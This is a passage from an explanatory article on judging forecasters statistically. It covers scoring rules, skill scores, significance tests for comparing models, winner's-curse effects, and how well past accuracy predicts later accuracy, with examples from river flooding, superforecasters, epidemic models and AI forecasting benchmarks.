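A forecaster can also give one quantile, such as the height that the river has a 90% chance of staying below. The quantile score then penalizes each centimetre of underestimation nine times as much as a centimetre of overestimation, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true 90% level. For a 99% quantile, the ratio is 99 to 1.

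### Skill scores

A Brier score of 0.0675 means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the river is to forecast. A skill score compares it with a baseline:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

The result is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the baseline and negative for worse ones. The usual baseline is the long-run frequency of the event, which in the valley is model A's constant 10%. Against this baseline, B's skill is 25% and C's is −31%. In Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. A constant forecast of 30%, the frequency of rain in those ten cases, would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill was 55%. Brier pointed out that nobody knows that frequency in advance. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.44, and the forecaster's skill against that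 baseline would be slightly higher.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which divide by the baseline's performance, are generally improper even when they are built on a proper rule. Suppose the scorer calculates skill for each week separately and averages the results. The baseline A has a squared error of 0.81 in a flood week but only 0.01 in a dry week. Dividing by these numbers makes a forecaster's squared error count 81 times as much in a dry week as in a flood week. A forecaster that believes the chance of flooding is 40% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.8%.

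Murphy showed that this incentive fades in the Brier skill score as the number of independent forecasts grows, provided the scorer averages the scores before dividing. It is simpler to choose between models by the difference in their average scores and to use skill scores only to explain the result.

### Log scores as evidence for a model

Unlike the other scores, a model's log scores add up to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the entire sequence of outcomes, which statisticians call the model's log evidence. This holds when the model forecasts one outcome at a time and each outcome is added to its data before the next forecast, because the probabilities it gave to what happened then multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence.

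In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging models by the forecasts they issued and the outcomes that followed. He called this approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". A model with many adjustable parameters gets no credit for fitting old data well, and its early forecasts, made before it had learned much, still count toward its total score.

In the valley, B's total log score is 9.7 higher than A's, so B gave the outcomes of the hundred weeks about 16,000 times the probability that A did. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with equal confidence in the two models should now favour B by about 16,000 to 1. This calculation assumes that one of the two models is right. If both are wrong, B is still the better of the pair, but the odds don't measure how good it is.

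Free energy, the score in the Gaia Network proposal, is an approximation to the same quantity. Many models contain things that nobody observes, such as how much water the soil upstream already holds. To compute the evidence exactly, a model would have to add up the probability of the gauge readings over every possible state of the soil, which is usually too much work. Variational inference replaces the exact beliefs about the soil with a simpler distribution, q. The variational free energy is then

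F = −ln P(readings) + KL(q ‖ exact beliefs)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since that divergence is never negative, F can't be lower than the negative log evidence, and it equals it only when q is exact. The modeller can compute F without knowing the exact beliefs, because it also equals the divergence of q from the model's prior beliefs, minus the average log probability that the model gives to the readings under q. The divergence from the prior is the penalty for complexity.

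A model's free energy depends on how accurate its calculations are as well as how well it describes the river. Suppose model B has hidden quantities, and the approximations used to infer them add 12 to its free energy, for a total of 34.8. Model A has no hidden quantities, so its free energy of 32.5 includes no approximation error. A would look better because its free energy is lower, even though B's equations give the readings a far higher probability.

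Free energies also depend on the data behind them. Recording the river's height in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the free energy of every reading, because each centimetre gets only a hundredth of the probability of a metre. A model with more sensors also has more readings to account for. Agents can use the free energy they compute on their own data to improve their own models, but not to compare themselves with rivals. To compare models, one scorer should collect every model's forecasts of the same readings, in the same units, and compute the log scores itself. B's shortcuts will then lower its score only as much as they worsen its forecasts.

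### How averaging and grouping change the winner

Even with the same scorer and data, the result depends on what the scorer averages. Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested this in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, using 67 months of spending data from their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians. They compared 24 forecasting methods, plus a simple reference, on 1,887 customers. The firm's own method takes spending from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth.

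On the market total, the firm's method came second of 19, and no rival was significantly better. On individual customers it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The two tests also differed in their dates, methods and error measures, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them with the same 19 methods and the same eight starting dates. The firm's method again came second on the total, but it came 17th on customers. Customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total, which makes it smooth enough for almost any method to forecast. The total typically moves by 7% of its average level in a month, compared with 32% for the median customer.

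The same reversal appeared in public sales data from Walmart, where a similar baseline came first of seven on total sales and last on individual products in individual stores. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one firm.

Islam and Mohammed also scored 80% and 95% prediction intervals instead of single-number forecasts. The new ranking of the 25 methods had a correlation of only 0.39 with the original ranking, and 0.02 for customers with intermittent spending. This finding is less secure than their first, because the two rankings largely agreed in the Walmart data, with a correlation of 0.89, and Islam and Mohammed don't know why the results differ.

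Series for different customers or rivers differ in scale, so a plain average of errors would mostly reflect the largest ones. To correct for this, forecasters can divide each series' score by a measure of that series' scale and then average the results, which gives a mean scaled score. They can also rank the models on each series and average the ranks. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing by average rank can select the wrong model even with a huge number of series.

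The simulation drew 100,000 series from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One model used that same curve, and the other used a narrower one with a standard deviation of 0.85. The table gives the models' mean ranks for forecasts of the 99% quantile, where 1 is best and 2 is worst.

| Outcomes per series | Correct model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| 28 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
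| 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 |

The correct model had the better mean score at all three lengths. But most short series contain no extreme value, and in those the narrow model scores slightly better because its quantile is lower. It scores much worse in the few that do contain one, but ranks don't reflect the size of the difference, so averaging them can favor the narrow model. With the continuous ranked probability score, which covers all quantiles, the correct model came out ahead every time under both methods of averaging.

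Corani and colleagues then compared two standard sales models on about 30,000 Walmart series. For the 99.5% quantile, the model that allows for larger spikes in demand had the better mean scaled score with each of the three scaling factors they used. The other model had the better mean rank, even with the longest available test period, 28 days. Nobody knows the true model for real sales, but earlier research also supports the model that allows for larger spikes. Corani and colleagues recommend the mean scaled score, checked with at least two scaling factors.

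Scaling errors inconsistently can reverse a comparison. Islam and Mohammed report that their firm's rule for choosing a method for each customer at first appeared worse than always using the old baseline, because they had divided the rule's errors by a smaller quantity than they used for the other methods. After they corrected this, the rule closed 55% of the gap between always using the baseline and picking the best method with hindsight. Using the neural network DeepAR for customers with enough history, and the baseline for the rest, closed 52%.

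### Training AI forecasters with different rules

Developers can also use a scoring rule to train a forecaster. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the eight. They ran the training once with each of five strictly proper rules, keeping the questions, settings and number of steps the same. Two of the rules came from the "beta" family, which lets the designer decide where errors count most. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%.

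The table shows the results on 965 new questions. Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, across ten ranges of probability. The last column shows the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Training rule | Brier score | Mean log score | Calibration error | Correct ordering |
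|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

About 28.5% of the questions resolved as yes, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model has a skill of 9% relative to this baseline, and the model trained with the Brier score has a skill of 19%. Training with any of the rules improved the forecasts, and most of the differences between rules are much smaller than this gain.

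In theory, the same forecasts score best under all five rules. But training stops after a limited number of steps, and during training the rules differ in how heavily they penalise each kind of error. The log score, for instance, gives an especially large penalty when a forecast assigns a low probability to an event that then happens.

The Brier-trained model's narrow lead disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of the two leading rules. The log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the two groups ordered events equally well. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule for a better Brier score.

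The models still differed in the kind of error they made. Using a statistical model of the forecasts, Turtel and colleagues estimated that the Brier-trained models drew more relevant information from the news they were given, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random variation. Averaging a model's answers over several runs can remove much of the random variation, so the Brier-trained models may be better for people who can do this, while those who act on a single answer have more reason to choose a log-trained one.

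## Telling a better forecaster from a lucky one

Over the hundred weeks, model B had a Brier score of 0.0675 and model A had 0.0900. One of them was bound to score better, even if they were equally good. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey with an average squared error of 1.80 and one from bond prices with 1.92. The survey has the lower error, but it may be "truly superior or merely lucky".

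### Comparing scores week by week

Much of the luck in a record is shared by all the models. For example, a season full of surprises worsens every model's score. The scorer should therefore compare two models by the difference between their scores each week, which cancels out whatever affects both equally.

| Kind of week | Weeks | A's squared error | B's squared error | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
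| Dangerous, flood | 8 | 0.8100 | 0.3600 | 0.4500 |
| Dangerous, dry | 12 | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | −0.1500 |
| Quiet, flood | 2 | 0.8100 | 0.9506 | −0.1406 |
| Quiet, dry | 78 | 0.0100 | 0.0006 | 0.0094 |

The differences average 0.0225 in B's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.138. The standard error of the average, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of weeks, or 0.0138. B's lead is therefore 1.63 standard errors. Two equally good models would end up at least that far apart about one time in ten, so the lead falls short of the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If the scorer had treated the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 0.029, and the scorer would have needed about four and a half times as many weeks to get the same precision.

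The scorer can estimate this precision before any outcome is known. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that the standard deviation due to chance in the difference between two average Brier scores is at most δ/√n, where n is the number of independent questions and δ is the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of forecasts. A and B differ by 30 percentage points in dangerous weeks and 7.5 in quiet ones, so δ is 0.15 and the standard deviation is at most 0.015.

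This result is compatible with the odds of 16,000 to 1 that the log scores gave B over A. Those odds assume that one of the models is right, whereas the paired test checks only whether B's average lead could be chance. On log scores, B's lead is 2.12 standard errors, just past the threshold.

### When one week resembles the next

The calculation so far treats the weeks as independent. But soil stays wet for weeks, so a model that gets soil moisture wrong may do badly several weeks in a row. Overlapping forecasts have the same effect. If every week the authority forecasts the river four weeks ahead, consecutive forecasts share three weeks of weather.

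The standard remedy is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*. It needs only the forecast errors, so it works for surveys, markets and models whose owners keep them secret, and with almost any score. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n]

Here d̄ is the average difference, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k weeks apart, and h is how many weeks ahead the models forecast. Positive covariances increase the standard error. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes them as typical of macroeconomic studies.

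Small samples need a further correction. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a comparison of models for Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses the one that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 60 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the factor is 0.81.

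For forecasts one week ahead, the formula includes no covariances, because an ideal forecaster's errors would be unrelated from week to week. Real forecasters' errors can be related. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) considers versions that include more covariances, such as one that gives less weight to those further apart. Suppose differences one week apart have a correlation of 0.3 and those further apart have none. Counting that correlation in full raises the standard error of B's lead to 0.0175, which reduces the lead to 1.29 standard errors.

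Coroneo and Iacone also found that the test gets worse at detecting real differences as dependence grows. Past a certain point it is useless because it often finds a difference between equally good forecasters. Simple baselines often cause such dependence because their errors tend to persist. In one of their examples, the test failed to establish that a simple statistical model predicted euro-area inflation better than a constant 2%, even at short horizons where the constant was less accurate. It can therefore be harder to show that a good forecaster beats a poor baseline than to show that it beats a close rival.

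The test also assumes that the true average difference stays the same throughout the record. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that if it changes, the standard test rarely gives a false alarm in a long record but may miss real differences. Diebold recommends plotting the differences over time and notes that a regression can show whether one forecaster's lead depends on conditions such as a recession.

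### How many questions it takes

Before starting a test, the scorer should decide how small a difference is worth detecting. If the true difference is D and the paired differences have a standard deviation s, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it with

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / D)²

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. For a Brier difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the answer is 28², or 784. Half the difference takes four times as many questions.

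In a realistic case, suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 50%, and another says 40% or 60% at random. The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 worse on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. Detecting the difference takes more questions than getting ahead does, and with 100 questions the test would detect it only 17% of the time.

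784 questions would take the farmer 15 years at one a week. Two rounds of ForecastBench contain that number, though many of the questions are related. Telling a better forecaster from a lucky one generally takes a much longer record when the events have a one-in-a-hundred chance.

MacKay won his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches. By his rule of thumb, the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin exceeds 0.02, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. The runner-up had submitted probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds.

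### Picking from many models

A chooser with a hundred models has more chances to be misled, but the number of questions needed grows slowly. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, prove that if the forecasters report honestly and the questions are independent, then

2 ln(n/δ) / ε²

questions are enough to pick a forecaster within ε of the best of n, except with probability δ. (In this formula, n counts forecasters and δ is the chance of failure.) They measure accuracy as 1 minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the true ones.

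The proof starts from the fact that a forecaster's expected quadratic score equals its accuracy minus a constant that is the same for every forecaster. Over m questions, the best forecaster's expected total therefore exceeds that of any unacceptable forecaster (one outside the margin) by more than mε. An unacceptable forecaster can win only if the best forecaster's total falls at least mε/2 below its expected value, or if some unacceptable forecaster's total rises at least mε/2 above its expected value.

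Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. Here, the chance of each such accident is below e^(−mε²/2). There are at most n accidents, so the total chance of failure is below n × e^(−mε²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For 100 forecasters, a margin of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,520 questions. Doubling the number of forecasters adds only about 139. But a margin of 0.1 is wide, since a forecaster that is 30 percentage points off on every question still scores within 0.09 of a perfect one. A margin of 0.01 requires about 152,000 questions.

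This worst-case bound allows for scores that swing between 0 and 1 on every question, and it doesn't account for the shared luck that cancels when forecasters are compared on the same questions. If the best forecaster knows the true probabilities, a paired calculation gives about 1,080 questions for the same 100 forecasters, margin of 0.01 and 5% chance of failure. Without such a forecaster, the number lies between that figure and the worst-case bound. Frongillo and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can improve on the bound's general form, ln(n)/ε², in the worst case, and some rules that discourage misreporting need far more questions.

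### Why the top score is too good

Even when the winning model is a good choice, its score usually exaggerates its skill, because good luck helped it win. Suppose that every event has a 50% chance and every model predicts 40% or 60% at random, independently of the others. The models are then equally good, and each has a true Brier score of 0.260. The table shows roughly what score to expect from the luckiest model.

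| Models tested | Best score over 100 questions | Best score over 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| 100 | 0.235 | 0.247 |
| 1,000 | 0.228 | 0.244 |

A forecaster that knew the true probabilities would score exactly 0.250. Even over 400 questions, the best of a hundred flawed models gets a lower (better) score than that forecaster, but its expected score on the next set of questions is still 0.260.

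When the models do differ in skill, only part of the winner's lead is luck. If true scores vary between models with variance τ² and chance adds variance s², a reasonable estimate of a model's true score is

average of all models + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (its score − average of all models)

If differences in skill and luck among the models both follow bell curves and are equally large, half of the winner's lead over the average model is luck. The simplest way to correct for this is to score the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

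### Aldous's paradox

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament that the best forecasters lose. It has 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The 300 contestants have typical errors, σ, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.3. On every question, a contestant's forecast is randomly either σ above or σ below the true probability, with forecasts below 0% raised to 0% and those above 100% lowered to 100%.

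In a contest between two people, a perfect forecaster won 87% of the time against one who was 10 points off. But with 300 contestants, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won.

The best contestants make almost identical forecasts, so their scores are almost the same and they have, in effect, one chance of winning between them. Contestants whose forecasts are 10 points off make many different errors, and a few happen to err mostly toward the actual outcomes. With enough such contestants, at least one is likely to beat the perfect forecasters.

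The result depends on including nearly perfect contestants. When Aldous raised everyone's error, to a range of 0.1 to 0.4 or 0.15 to 0.45, the better forecasters were again more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. Errors are also independent in his main model, but he acknowledges that people who rely on the same incomplete evidence tend to err in the same direction, which leaves fewer distinct ways to be lucky.

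For someone who only needs a good forecaster, the paradox is also less serious than it sounds. The 100th contestant is 10 percentage points off, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. The paradox is more serious when prizes and job offers go only to the winner, because a hundred better forecasters may get nothing.

### Testing the winner

A test designed to compare two models is too lenient when one of them was chosen as the best of many. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls the underlying problem data snooping, which means using the same data more than once to draw conclusions or select a model. He considers it almost unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to test on.

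White's reality check tests the hypothesis that even the best model is no better than a chosen baseline. The scorer draws weeks at random from the record, with repeats, and recalculates every model's average lead over the baseline. The scorer usually draws the weeks in blocks, to preserve the links between neighbouring weeks. The scorer then subtracts each model's actual average lead, so that none has a real advantage, and notes the largest lead that remains. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large a lead the best model could have by luck alone.

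One model tested alone needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors to pass at the 5% level. The best of a hundred models needs a lead of about 3.3 standard errors if their leads vary independently, and less if many of the models are nearly the same. The method accounts for similarity between models because it uses the same weeks for all of them. But it will be too lenient if it leaves out models that anyone tried and discarded.

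Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, offer a method that needs no baseline and may return several models. The scorer tests whether all the candidate models are equally good. If the test rejects this, the scorer drops the worst model and tests the rest, repeating until a test does not reject. The remaining models form the confidence set. With enough data, a 95% set contains the best model at least 95% of the time. Repeating the test doesn't compound the risk of error, because once only equally good models remain, a further test has at most a 5% chance of dropping any of them.

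A short or uninformative record leaves many models in the set. A rough calculation that treats the valley's hundred weeks as independent puts all three models in the 95% set. The 90% set excludes C but keeps A, whose forecast never changes, along with B.

Hansen and colleagues applied the method to US inflation forecasts. It kept few models for the earlier period, when inflation was volatile, and more for the later period, when inflation was smoother. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) reported that, because of a programming error, they had used the wrong test statistic with their rule for dropping models, both in this example and in their simulations. The error affects the published sets of models but not the procedure itself.

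### Linked questions

A long list of questions may contain few independent events. If every pair of score differences has a correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is again the number of questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred questions carry as much information as nine independent ones. Even a million such questions are worth fewer than ten.

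Witkowski and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where all the events are copies of one event, no selection rule can reliably find the best forecaster, however many copies there are. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on whether the same levee breaks. One forecaster says 30% every time and another says 60%. If the levee breaks, the second forecaster scores better on all hundred questions, even if the true chance was 30%.

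The answers to different questions about AI and politics often depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine testing AI systems on questions about US policy in 2025, using only what was known in September 2024. Many answers would depend on the November election. If many systems with different biases were compared, one that happened to treat the eventual winner as certain could rank first without being a better forecaster in general.

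One recommendation is to compare the models over several separate test periods. Each period needs its own forecast date and its own outcomes, or the same election could affect them all. Within a period, the scorer can group the questions that depend on the same event, average the score differences in each group, and count each group as a single observation.

### What to publish beside a ranking

A ranking should show how far each model trails the leader and how uncertain that gap is. If we treat the weeks as independent, the ranking for the valley might look like this.

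| Model | Brier score | B's lead | 95% interval for the lead | In the 90% set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0675 | – | – | Yes |
| A | 0.0900 | 0.0225 | −0.005 to 0.050 | Yes |
| C | 0.1177 | 0.0502 | 0.003 to 0.098 | No |

Each interval compares one pair of models and doesn't account for B having been picked as the best of three. The scorer should also publish the number of questions, the number of separate events behind them, and how the standard errors account for correlation over time. Buyers need to know how many models and versions the scorer or the vendors tried, including those left out of the table. If the winner has a score on later questions, it should be reported beside the original score.

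The scorer should fix the length of the test in advance. Anyone who checks the table every week and stops as soon as the leader passes the 5% threshold will declare a false winner far more than 5% of the time. Coroneo and Iacone mention newer sequential tests that require no assumptions about dependence, but these tests need score differences with a fixed limit, which rules out the log score.

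## Whether a good record predicts later accuracy

A test can show that model B really was better than model A over the hundred weeks, but the farmer needs a model for next season. To find out whether past accuracy predicts later accuracy, researchers score forecasters on one set of questions and again on a later set. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, a forecaster's expected lead over the average in the second period is r times its lead in the first, with both leads measured in standard deviations. The rest of the first lead came from luck or from skill that no longer applies.

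### Superforecasters from one year to the next

The best-known evidence about human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project. It was one of several research groups in a series of tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how all the groups gave their volunteers the same questions, with horizons from a few weeks to several months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters from the first year together in elite teams.

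*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters, the top performers in the Good Judgment Project, stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. Because luck helps people reach the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, and Dan Gardner report that the correlation between individuals' accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from year to year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) concludes that luck cannot explain their success.

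Luck can't explain all of it, but the two figures are inconsistent if only the forecasters' own skill carried over. The top 2% of a bell curve average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should average about 1.6 the following year, and only about 27% of them should make the top 2% again. A likely reason for the much higher figure is that the project changed their working conditions. Their new teammates were also superforecasters, and people on these teams were more likely than others to share news and question each other. Training also helped, and the project's researchers put its effect at 6% to 11% a year in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

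The study is therefore good evidence for picking people by their record and then putting them in strong teams. It is weaker evidence of how they would have done if they had kept working alone, which is what someone hiring a single superforecaster needs to know.

How long a record must be to be useful depends on what else the chooser knows. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* compares past scores with psychological tests as predictors of later accuracy. The tests were useful when people had answered few questions, but past scores became the better predictor as people answered more. Traits associated with accuracy in the project included numerical reasoning, political knowledge and a willingness to consider opposing evidence.

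### Epidemic and weather models

The rankings of epidemic models are much less stable. In a 2022 paper, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues scored 27 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub that had regularly forecast deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Each model's accuracy varied widely with the date, the state and the forecast horizon, and about a third of the models did no better than a naive baseline. The hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, was the most consistently accurate.

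If the same teams had stayed ahead, the hub could have improved the ensemble by giving them more weight. Ray, Brooks and colleagues tried this in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (2023). They found that the teams' relative performance varied too much for weighting to be dependable, and judged the unweighted median of all the teams' forecasts a good choice for public health officials. Weights based on past accuracy could help where some teams had a stable record of doing well.

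Models forecasting influenza in the United States were similarly inconsistent over two winters. Mathis, Webber and colleagues reported in 2024 that six of 23 models predicted hospital admissions better than a simple baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did so in 2022–23. The ensemble came second in the first winter and fifth in the second. The course of an epidemic can change within weeks if a new variant appears or people behave differently, and a model that did well while cases rose steadily may do badly when they begin to fall.

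Weather models are easier to judge by their records, because the physics of the atmosphere is the same every year and outcomes arrive daily. Weather centres have enough data to divide the record by variable, height, region and lead time, and the most accurate model often differs from one part to another. In 2023, Google DeepMind compared its new AI model, GraphCast, with the European weather centre's leading physical model on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. Most of the combinations on which the physical model did better were in the stratosphere, where the difference would matter little to an airline or a farmer. The European centre has since begun running its own AI model alongside the physical one. The river authority could likewise use one model for tomorrow's rain and another for next week's.

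### AI systems and the best human forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by accuracy. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

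Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding equality, and the institute describes the result as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead. It warns that the comparison grows less reliable as the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts age, and it planned a new round with them for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment adds that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and update them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point agrees with the evidence on teams.

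Metaculus uses a more up-to-date human benchmark. Each season it compares a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters, the Pros, on questions both answered. The table combines figures from *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus' analyses, and Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

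| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

AI forecasters trailed by about one point in 2026, although their record as of mid-2025 suggested a gap of 10 or 20 points. That record came from bots that ran on older models, and the first four seasons showed no sign of steady improvement.

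Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on ordinary questions. Wilson's results are consistent with AI forecasters nearly equaling the best people, but not with beating them. Pros still hold the top four places in his individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Cup decided on 5 September 2026. An AI had never won before. But the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a Cup has only about fifty questions. Points also depend on how long a forecast stays close to the truth, so a bot can gain by checking the news around the clock as well as by judging well. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter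 whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head contests. The remark deserves some weight because it goes against the interest of Preseen, which benefits from good results in the Cup.

### How long AI forecasters stay ahead

In its comparison with the Pros, Metaculus also tested whether a bot's record carries over to other questions. In spring 2026, it ranked the bots on questions that the Pros did not answer, formed teams from the top of that ranking, and scored the teams on the 99 questions that the Pros did. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well. Larger teams, which took in bots with worse records, did clearly worse. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. So the record helped separate good bots from poor ones, at least within a season.

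A bot's past record was much less useful for picking the best of the good bots. The top bot by itself scored −4.51 on the spring questions, worse than teams of two to ten bots. In that tournament, the average scores of the top ten ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and the 95% interval for each bot was typically about 8.5 points wide, so most of the order within the top ten could be chance.

There is less evidence on whether accuracy carries over from one season to the next. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared the results of the spring 2026 Cup with the interim standings for summer. Four of the spring top ten, two people and two bots, were in the top ten again, but Preseen's bot had fallen from third to 40th.

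Four names in both top tens is more impressive the more serious competitors there were. In spring, 54 people answered more than three-quarters of the questions. If both top tens were drawn at random from a group of that size, about two names would appear in both on average, and four or more would about 7% of the time. That suggests some lasting skill, though the standings were provisional and not everyone enters twice.

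In the final summer results, the winning bot was one that Jeffrey Liang had built in under 150 hours. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. At the time of the Hindustan Times report, the same bot was also leading a separate Metaculus contest for AI systems. This is some evidence that its skill extends to other questions, but because the two contests overlapped in time, it is not evidence that the skill will last. Metaculus (2026) scheduled the next Cup for 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027.

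### When the model has been replaced

An AI model may have a successor before it has much of a record. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in early September 2026. By the third week of November, Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to its leaderboard, so a model with a successor after eleven weeks would be listed for less than four weeks before the successor came out.

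The predecessor's record is a rough guide to a new version's accuracy, but new versions do not always forecast better. In spring 2026 Metaculus compared 65 of its standard-prompt bots on the same questions. With both models set to reason at length, the GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 points and the GPT-5.2 bot 8.6. A bot running o3, an older OpenAI model, averaged 8.5. The intervals overlap, so GPT-5.2 may not be worse than GPT-5.1, but these results gave buyers no reason to expect better forecasts from the upgrade.

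Keeping the old version is also risky, because its knowledge becomes outdated and its rivals improve. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Metaculus' own bots finished fourth, sixth, first and second in the first four tournaments, when using a leading model was enough to give them an advantage. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 bot makers in a survey were also using leading models, and the best of Metaculus' bots came tenth. In spring 2026, none made the top ten.

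By the summary's estimate, leading models gain about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus' scale. At that rate, GPT-5.1's 2.4-point lead over the next in-house bot equals less than three months of progress.

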